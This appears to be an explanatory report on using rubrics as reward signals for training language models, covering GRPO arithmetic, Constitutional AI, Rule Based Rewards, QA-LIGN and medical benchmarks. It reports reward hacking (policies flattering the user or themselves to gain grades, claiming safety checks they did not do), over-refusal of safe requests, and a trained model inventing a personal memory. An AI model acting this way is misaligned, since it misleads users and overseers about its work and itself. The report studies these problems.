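# Rubrics as reward signals in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

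## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and in the last few years developers of large language models have started using them to grade their models' output. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, one language model grades another's answers against a rubric, and training adjusts the model being graded to raise its grades. The rubric takes the place of the human raters or answer key used in other training methods.

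*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit sentences in natural language, they have a definite structure, each is distinct from the others, and a grader can check each one separately and reproduce the result. A bare score out of ten has none of these properties. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria somewhere in training or data preparation. The reports document the practice only partly, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the training depends on it.

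### Why developers use rubrics

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. The language model learns to produce responses that get high scores.

The comparisons are expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. He describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A new family of models also tends to need new comparisons, because comparisons help most when they concern responses from the model in training or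 a close relative of it.

Estimates of the price per item vary. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at $1.30 to $1.55 and a synthetic one, which one language model generates and another labels, at one or two cents. The human figure estimates what it would cost to repeat the exercise, based on the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset. Others have paid less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. Even ten cents is about five times the higher synthetic price, so synthetic comparisons seem to be cheaper, though how much cheaper is uncertain.

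In the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, human comparisons never beat synthetic ones at equal cost. On helpfulness, however, they overtook the synthetic ones in two of three model families once the human budget reached $13,000. Spending more on synthetic data had stopped improving results well before $1,000. Human labels can also be inconsistent. When two of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs of responses for each task, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and only 60% of the summary pairs.

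The reward model gives scores without reasons. The usual way to get scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If it is 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time. *Lecture 8*, a lecture on the website of Lambert's book, lists what goes into the score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the interface on the annotator's screen. Nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

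Reward models can learn preferences that developers don't want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the models tested preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Such superficial features correlated with the trained models' preferences at +0.36 and with people's preferences at −0.12. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces other biases to the base model underlying the reward model, so better comparisons alone would not necessarily remove them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is part of a line of research that tries to work out after the fact why a reward model gave the score it did. With a rubric, anyone can read which criteria a response failed, but the rubric doesn't show why the grader reached that judgment. In rubric-based training the grader is a language model, and it may have similar biases, since *Flattery, Fluff, and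 Fog* tested language models that grade responses directly as well as reward models.

In some fields developers need neither annotators nor a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to compare the model's final answer with the known one, or to run its code against tests. Shan and Shao accept that in mathematics and programming these checks are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics. But many questions people ask a language model have no answer that a program can check. A reply to a medical question may give the right drug but omit the necessary warning, or explain the condition well but get the dose wrong. Rubrics are most useful for tasks like this, where a response deserves partial credit or the explanation matters as much as the conclusion.

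Rubrics also take work to write. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to Chen and colleagues. Few developers could commission expert criteria for every prompt in a training set, so in practice a language model writes most of them. If a model also grades the responses, the method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which an AI model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF.

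### The five stages

The language model being trained is the policy, and each response it generates during training is a rollout. A criterion is one checkable statement about a response, usually weighted by importance. The judge, which many papers call a verifier, is the language model that decides whether a rollout meets a criterion. Its decision on one criterion for one rollout is a verdict, normally 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training has five stages: writing the criteria, sampling rollouts, judging them, combining the verdicts into one reward, and updating the policy.

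*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, gives a fairly simple, concrete example of the whole process. The paper's models trained with rubrics beat models trained on ratings a judge gave without a rubric.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for a similar number of science prompts. For each prompt, the model was also given a trusted reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. It had to sort its criteria into four classes. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, Important ones cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional ones cover helpful extras, and Pitfalls cover likely mistakes. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the medical rubrics averaged 7.5, close to the minimum.

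Gunjal and colleagues also wanted every criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader without specialist knowledge could apply it. For example, a judge needs medical knowledge to decide whether a dose is appropriate, but only needs to be able to read to check whether the response recommends about 150 mEq. The drawback is that a mistake in the reference answer carries over into the rubric, and a judge without specialist knowledge will not catch it. The more common fault at this stage is that model-written criteria favour surface features such as format and length and miss requirements that the prompt leaves implicit.

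The next stage is sampling. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with enough randomness for the rollouts to differ. They need to differ because training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout. The weakness of this stage is that if no rollout ever meets a criterion, the policy gets no example of how to meet it.

The judge, in this case GPT-4o-mini, then grades the rollouts in one of two ways. With explicit aggregation, it assesses each criterion separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. Medical prompts have 7.5 criteria on average, so 16 rollouts require an average of 120 verdicts per prompt. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric at once and gives each response a single rating from 1 to 10. This takes only 16 calls but leaves no record of which criteria each response met. Either way, the judge may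 be biased, for instance by the order of the criteria or in favour of responses from its own model family.

For explicit aggregation the formula is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, each c is the verdict on it, and k is the number of criteria. With positive weights, the reward lies between 0 (the rollout meets no criteria) and 1 (it meets all of them). Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts. Otherwise, a prompt with 20 criteria would typically have a higher maximum reward than a prompt with 7. A flat sum treats the criteria as independent, so enough minor successes can make up for failing a criterion that the rest of the answer depends on.

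Finally, an optimisation algorithm changes the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The effect of a reward therefore depends on how it compares with the group's mean. A score of 0.6 makes a rollout more probable in a group with a mean of 0.4, but less probable in one with a mean of 0.8. When all the rollouts for a prompt score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the rollouts were all excellent or all terrible.

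Developers can also use PPO or DPO instead of GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward, and reinforces behaviour that earns more than predicted. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reinforcement learning loop and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which developers can select using rubric scores. With any of these algorithms, the policy may learn to comply only superficially. Shan and Shao give the example of a model that writes that it has ensured safety without doing any of the reasoning that safety would require.

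### A worked example

The appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* contains a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40 mEq/L) by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq in that period because correcting the acidosis too quickly is also risky.

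The rubric has seven criteria: two Essential, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall. In the appendix their weights run from 5 down to −1, but for training Gunjal and colleagues replaced such numbers with one fixed weight per class: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They also phrased Pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The Pitfall here is failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. In the appendix it has a weight of −1, against 5 for an Essential criterion. With the training weights, avoiding it is worth nearly as much as meeting an Essential criterion and more than meeting an Important one. The maximum score is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3 points.

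The four responses in the table are invented, to show the arithmetic on a group small enough to follow.

| Criterion | Class | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the dose formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
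| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall, stated positively | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Points | | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Reward | | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
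| GRPO advantage | | | 1.19 | 0.57 | −0.29 | −1.47 |

Response A is complete. B works carefully through the calculation, explains that the patient should get only part of the 780 mEq at first, and warns about overcorrection, but never gives the size of that first dose. C tersely names the formula and its result, recommends 150 mEq over four hours, and adds a one-line warning about correcting too fast. D only repeats the patient's values and observes that the acidosis is severe.

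The mean reward is 0.637 and the standard deviation is 0.305, so C's advantage is (0.547 − 0.637) / 0.305, or about −0.29. Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. That shrinks all four advantages but doesn't change their signs. Either way, the update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

Training reinforces B and discourages C, even though the question was how much bicarbonate to give and only C answers it. The instructions to the rubric-writing model describe a response as invalid if it lacks an Essential item, but the weighted sum doesn't enforce this, so B loses only 1.0 point out of 5.3. A teacher might defend the ranking because B explains much more than C, but a nurse waiting to set up the infusion would probably prefer C.

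C's negative advantage also depends on which other responses were sampled. If the policy had not produced A, the group would be B, C and D, the mean would fall, and C's advantage would be about +0.12, so training would reinforce the same text.

A single wrong verdict has a similar effect. Suppose the judge credits C with explaining why only a partial correction comes first. The mistake is easy to make because C does warn about correcting too fast, and the two criteria ask for nearly the same thing. C's reward rises to 0.68 and its advantage to about +0.03, so an error on one Important criterion is enough to make training encourage C very slightly instead of discouraging it. This example is small, with numbers that make the sign easy to flip, and in a group of 16 one rollout would move the mean much less. But in a group of any size, small errors can flip the sign of the advantage for responses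 near the average.

The same formula covers RLVR. With a single criterion of weight 1, checked by a program, the reward is the result of that check, so Gunjal and colleagues treat RLVR as a special case of rubric rewards. Suppose the only criterion in the bicarbonate example were a programmed check for the 150 mEq dose. A and C would score 1 and B and D would score 0, giving advantages of +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. This check would ignore the quality of the rest of the answer, whereas under the seven-item rubric a good explanation can outweigh a missing dose.

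The equivalence is only arithmetic, though. A language model judging whether a response explains something may give different verdicts on the same text, whereas a program that looks for a number will not. Moving from one programmed check to seven judged criteria therefore exposes training to inconsistent verdicts, which RLVR largely avoids.

Developers who agree on all five stages disagree about where the standard for a good answer should come from. Some apply fixed principles to every prompt, some write a checklist for each prompt, some revise the criteria while the policy trains, and some prefer to judge the answer as a whole, without a list. They also disagree about how accurate the judge must be, how to combine its verdicts into one reward, what PPO, GRPO and DPO do with that reward, and whether a higher score means a better answer.

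## Fixed principles applied to every prompt

The seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are useful only for grading answers to that question. A developer can avoid writing a new list for each prompt by applying one set of principles to all of them. These principles may be broad, such as a preference for the less harmful of two responses, or narrow, such as a rule that a refusal should include a short apology.

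Shan and Shao write P(R) for a distribution over possible sets of criteria R before anyone has seen the prompt, and P(R | x) for the distribution given the prompt x. A prompt-specific rubric is one choice from P(R | x). Fixed principles are the same for every x, so the method depends on how well they transfer between prompts.

### The case for a short public list

The main attraction of fixed principles is that people can read them and argue with them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. Even when a developer publishes the labels, nobody can summarise their combined effect. Bai and colleagues instead wrote 16 principles for comparing responses, which anyone could read in a few minutes. Someone who dislikes one of them can propose different wording. Bai and colleagues also argue that developers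 of a general AI system can't avoid choosing principles and can only decide whether to let outsiders see them.

The 16 principles produced labels for 182,831 prompts. Giving each prompt its own rubric, at the average of 7.5 criteria that Gunjal and colleagues had for medical questions, would require about 1.4 million criteria. A language model could write that many, but no outsider could check them all, and a bias that recurred in thousands of rubrics might go unnoticed.

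A principle also applies to prompts that nobody foresaw, and it is easy to change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, reports that some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing a problem like this in human labels often means relabelling data or collecting more. With written rules, the developer can edit the rule and run the grader again.

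### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful about its response, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advised the user against hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised responses.

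The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when they revised without a critique. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique does not reliably show why a response changed.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them using one of the 16 principles. One principle favours the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, so a 55% to 45% preference counted for less than a clear one. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model (a reward model in this report's terms) on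 these AI labels about harm and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used its score as the reward.

Unlike in the rubric training described earlier, no judge checks a response against all the principles, and there are no separate verdicts to add up. Each principle affects some of the comparisons, and the preference model combines their effects into one score. Although the principles are public, a developer can't look up which of them a low-scoring response violated.

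Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than models trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite even, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that dodged the question, while the human labels came from an earlier period when workers tended to reward evasion. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from the change in instructions, though the mismatch also illustrates how human labels go out of date.

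With too much training, the model became harsh or added the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its responses to hostile prompts. A judge applying a general principle about kindness has little reason to mark this phrase down, even when it is irrelevant to the question. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading the responses.

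### More specific rules

Mu and colleagues thought that an instruction to choose the less harmful response left the judge too much discretion. They wanted to control which requests the model refused and how it worded the refusal. Their method starts by sorting prompts into categories, each calling for one of three types of response. The model should comply with harmless requests. It should refuse requests for criminal advice with a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If someone expresses a wish to self-harm, it should acknowledge their feelings but decline to describe methods.

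For each type, the researchers wrote yes-or-no propositions, such as that the response contains an apology or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward is then:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature of the response. Some features are the grader's probabilities for single propositions, and others combine these into the probability that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal". Each w is a weight, and N is between 18 and 23 depending on the type of response. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of helpfulness alone. Without the rules, it gave similar scores to good refusals, bad refusals and responses that contained forbidden content.

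Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to examples rather than setting them by hand. They generated four responses to each prompt whose order of merit they already knew. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure looks for weights that put the better response in each pair at least one point ahead:

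loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse response − reward of better response)

If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 1. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The policy then trains with PPO on the total reward.

Researchers on the team compared three versions of the model without knowing which was which. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only if both are.

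| Training data or method | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rules scored 5.4 points higher than the model trained on human labels, but only 1.3 points higher than the model with no safety training, and each score has a standard error of about one point. The human-label model did badly because it refused too much. An early version refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples in which annotators had ranked a needless refusal low. The team corrected the data before the final comparison.

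The benefit of the rules is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier not used in the rules, rated 95.2% of responses safe from the model trained with rules, 85.7% from the helpfulness-only model, and 98.8% from the model trained on human safety labels. So the rules seem to give a better balance between safety and helpfulness, but not the safest model. Mu and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to break down into simple propositions.

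Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, try to keep the broad principles and still get specific checks. They had language models expand helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, which they edited lightly and then left unchanged throughout training. Some questions have yes-or-no answers and others call for a grade from A to F. The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge grades both versions. Grades on related questions combine into a score between −1 and 1 for each principle, with some yes-or-no questions acting as gates. The reward for a version is:

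R = min(harmlessness, average of the three principle scores)

A harmful answer can't make up for the harm by being very helpful. Unlike in Constitutional AI, a developer can also see which questions a response failed.

The readable questions don't guarantee sensible incentives, though. To encourage self-correction, Dineen and colleagues add a bonus of ten times the improvement between the draft (R₁) and the revision (R₂). When the revision is better, the total is:

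R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁

Because of the minus sign, a worse draft raises the reward for any given revision. If both versions score 0.6, the policy gets 1.2. If the draft scores −1 and the revision 0.6, it gets 15.6. Dineen and colleagues observed that harmful drafts persisted after 100 training steps, and expected longer training to fix this. The formula gives some reason to doubt that, because it rewards the policy for writing worse drafts.

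The revisions, at least, were much safer. Dineen and colleagues started with a model that had already been modified to comply with harmful requests, and trained it with QA-LIGN, using GRPO, for 100 steps. Afterward, 18.7% of its responses to six sets of harmful prompts were unsafe. Training with DPO instead gave 34.9% after 100 steps and took 800 steps to reach 18.4%. On HarmBench, which uses stronger attacks, the 800-step DPO model was safer than QA-LIGN, with 43.0% unsafe responses against 51.8%. QA-LIGN wrongly refused only 0.67% of harmless requests, against 4.8% and 6.5% for the two DPO models, though this test had only 200 prompts.

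Comparing QA-LIGN with DPO by number of training steps makes QA-LIGN look more efficient than it is, because each of its steps takes far more computation. By the paper's formula, 167 questions for 5 rollouts on each of 16 prompts come to 13,360 judge calls per step, whereas DPO needs none. Dineen and colleagues also argue that the policy would struggle to game 167 independent checks at once. But the same model answers all 167 questions, so a trick that works on one may well work on others.

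### How developers use principles now

Shan and Shao list IterAlign, ICAI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment among the methods that came after Constitutional AI and Rule Based Rewards and apply a fixed set of principles to all inputs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public statements of how each company's models should behave.

Publishing such a document doesn't make it a training criterion. A developer could use it to instruct human annotators, write example responses or prompt a judge that scores rollouts. Only the last use makes it a rubric in the sense used here. The older papers describe in detail the judge and the reward used in their experiments. But Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research and wanted a wider group of people to redevelop them, and Mu and colleagues say that their example policy doesn't reflect any real one.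 We therefore can't infer from either paper that a current model learns from its developer's published principles in the same way.

The evidence is more direct for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that its training combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward". The company's post on the Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of a task that usually lacks a verifiable reward. According to a blogger's summary, also titled *Kimi K2*, the model generates responses to general prompts, then acts as a critic and ranks them in pairs against core rubrics, "perspective" rubrics and human-annotated rubrics. The core rubrics presumably apply to every prompt. Because K2 judges its own responses, it might reward its own habits, but this is a guess, not a reported result.

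For *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, including researchers from Ant Group, collected more than 10,000 rubrics. Some apply to a whole dataset or type of task, and others to a single prompt. One general rubric for creative and empathetic responses has three criteria, which cover emotional connection, intellectual substance and quality of writing.

Early in training, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues looked through rollouts with suspiciously high rewards, identified the recurring tricks and wrote a separate rubric to catch two of them. A response that opens by praising the user's question, or that praises itself, gets zero whatever its other merits. They say this veto prevented the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs and let them train for longer, but they give no figures.

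Huang and colleagues' model, Rubicon-preview, gained an average of 5.2 points over its base model on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. Its score on one of them, Judgemark, rose by 13 points, and without that benchmark the average gain would be 3.9. The model lost 1.9 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Huang and colleagues say that it kept its general abilities. Its average on reasoning tests did stay about the same, but it gained 4.2 points on one mathematics test and lost 4.3 on a programming test.

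*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon-preview with a model trained from the same base using the paper's own method, which mixes several kinds of reward. That model improved on all five benchmarks, with the average rising from 60.7 to 65.4, and the paper contrasts this result with Rubicon-preview. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it suggests that a large collection of rubrics doesn't ensure consistent gains.

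Huang and colleagues also found that different rubrics conflicted. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered the model's IFEval score by 5.9 points, while training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They reduced the conflict by training in stages, starting with instructions and moving on to creative tasks. This suggests that one set of principles might not suit every prompt, since a standard that improves poems may make the model worse at following a word limit.

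### What general principles miss

The main objection to fixed principles is that they leave out what a particular prompt needs. No general list specifies that the patient in the bicarbonate example should get about 150 mEq in the first four hours. Under a principle that favours accurate, safe and well-explained answers, response B might rank above C, even though B never gives the dose. Generic rubrics also produced weak results in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues cite separate work in which fixed rubrics approximated complex reward functions poorly.

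One of the examples Huang and colleagues showcase has a similar problem. They trained a model with a rubric for plain, restrained narrative and asked when in its life it had felt most alive. The base model replied that it was an AI without personal experiences and offered to help the user think through the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened. The rubric rewards authenticity of voice and concrete detail but has no criterion for whether the story is true. That would be fine if the user had asked for fiction, but someone who sincerely asks a chatbot about itself probably wants to know that it has no such memories. The response also isn't very plain, since it describes the narrator's body as "a symphony of ache".

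Defenders of fixed principles can reply that the list doesn't have to contain the answer, because a judge with medical knowledge can infer from the bicarbonate question that an accurate response must give the dose, and mark B down. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harm, so this reply should get stronger as judges improve. But if the judge decides what accuracy requires in each case, the public can no longer read the standard that determines the reward, and two judges applying the same published principle could train quite different models.

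More detailed rules reduce this discretion but cover less than general principles do. Dineen and colleagues admit that a harmful behaviour may go unpenalised if none of their 167 questions covers it. A vague principle against harm might catch it if the judge recognised the harm.

The case for fixed principles is strongest for requirements that vary little between prompts. A response shouldn't flatter the user to get a better grade, whether the subject is poetry or bicarbonate, and a developer gains little by rewriting that rule for each prompt. The correct dose of bicarbonate varies, so a criterion written for the particular prompt is better suited to checking it.

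## A checklist written for each prompt

Before training starts, the writer of a prompt-specific rubric works out most of what a good answer should contain. The method therefore depends on the writer knowing the answer or being able to look it up.

### Specific criteria compared with generic ones

*RubricRAG* (2026), by Dhole and Agichtein, compares human-written rubrics at several levels of detail. Rubrics written for the specific question were more accurate at identifying the better of two responses. The test was probably easier than judging responses in training, because a person wrote the good response and a model given randomly chosen rubrics wrote the bad one. In training, a judge has to rank rollouts from a single policy, which tend to resemble each other.

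Gunjal and colleagues compared generic and prompt-specific rubrics in training. They used the rubric score itself as the reward, whereas other researchers had used checklists to choose response pairs for DPO. One version of their model learned from four equally weighted generic criteria covering correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. Other versions learned from rubrics that a model had written for each medical or science prompt. The generic criteria gave poor results, which they attribute to the requirements and common mistakes that such a list leaves out.

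Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model, though, and a stronger one might have got more out of the same four criteria.

The best version used prompt-specific rubrics with implicit aggregation. The baseline also used a single rating from 1 to 10, but its judge received only the prompt and the response. Compared with this baseline, the rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. In an abstract released in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues reported a slightly smaller gain of 28% on a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench.

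The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is in some ways more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. HealthBench grades responses with physicians' prompt-specific rubrics, so training on rubrics is close to practicing for the test, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

Explicit aggregation did worse. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to expect it to do better. One is that separate criteria allow more possible scores. A pass-or-fail check allows two and a rating from 1 to 10 allows ten, while the bicarbonate rubric allows 34. Finer scores should mean fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from ties.

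The other reason is statistical. Suppose the judge's errors on different criteria are independent of each other, average zero and all have variance τ². The error in the weighted average then has variance:

τ² / M, where M = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With seven equal weights, M is 7. With the training weights of the bicarbonate rubric, it is 5.3² / 4.37, or about 6.4, so the typical error in the reward is about 40% of the typical error in one verdict. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by several criteria don't cancel out this way. A judge that gives too much credit to confident writing will probably do so on most of the criteria. The formula also doesn't account for the noise in a single overall rating, which performed better in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

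General criteria are still useful when each prompt has its own specific ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. Each research goal has its own ten criteria, and the judge counts a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also breaks none of seven general guidelines on matters such as detail, justification and cost. When a small policy was trained with both kinds of standard, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that its plans met 29.7% of the criteria, compared with 20.9% without the specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Claude used both kinds of standard when grading, so dropping either from training was likely to lower the score. Even so, the general guidelines seem to have contributed about as much as the specific criteria.

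### Rubrics written by experts

The 262 physicians who wrote the HealthBench rubrics came from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The benchmark scores responses on five axes, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench prompt about a friend who has eaten peanuts and is turning pale, with a badly swollen throat and difficulty breathing. The user asks whether to just take over-the-counter medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both told the user to phone for emergency help immediately and mentioned an EpiPen. Gemini's response scored 21% on the physicians' rubric, and Claude's scored 34%. Most lay readers would probably have been satisfied with either response, so the physicians evidently wanted more than general helpfulness.

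Experts wrote the criteria for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark in law and finance. The 182 contributors included lawyers with law degrees and finance professionals with a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks inspired by their own work and 10 to 30 criteria for each task, 19,356 in total.

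For each criterion, the writer first chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole-number weight within that level's range. Weights run from −10 to 10, excluding 0. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

Akyürek and colleagues also required each criterion to be correct, to test only one thing, to contain all the information needed to apply it, and to be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect response without penalising the same mistake twice.

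A second expert then edited each rubric and gave the writer feedback, and an automated check tested for breaches of the rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the listed criteria are valid, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because someone who reviews criteria one at a time may not notice that one is missing.

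Experts also write faulty criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry part of another expert-written benchmark, ProfBench, from their experiments because some of its criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be.

### What a reference answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare physicians' criteria with model-written ones. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, a subset they call HealthBench-1k.

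| Training method | HealthBench-1k score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone. Showing the judge the reference without any criteria raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%, while a rubric written without the reference raised it to 32.0%. Using the reference to write the rubric worked better than either.

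Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses ratings against a reference answer, but the margin is only 0.3 points and they give no error bars. Elsewhere in the paper, what seems to be the same setup as the last row of the table scores 37.2% instead of 35.9%. If a repeat can move the score by 1.3 points, a lead of 0.3 is no evidence of a difference, and a lead of 1.1 doesn't show that model-written rubrics are better than physicians' rubrics. The gap of 3.9 points between rubrics written with and without a reference answer is more likely to be real.

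The model that imitated expert answers came last. One reason may be that the expert answers in HealthBench are not especially good. Tkachenko and colleagues found that they don't score highly on the physicians' rubrics, and so treated them as examples instead of ideal answers. A rubric writer can take the useful facts from such an answer without copying its faults. Gunjal and colleagues also warned their rubric-writing model that the reference answer might not be exhaustive.

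Access to a reference answer mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. When six models wrote rubrics without one, the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% (Qwen-32B) to 34.2% (GPT-4o). The much smaller Qwen-7B did slightly better than Qwen-32B, with 31.9%. Giving o3-mini reference answers raised its score from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger difference than between the best and worst of the six. All six are old models, and newer ones may depend less on a reference.

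Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to help. Removing the labels that mark each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%, though this may be noise. Removing the Pitfalls made no difference.

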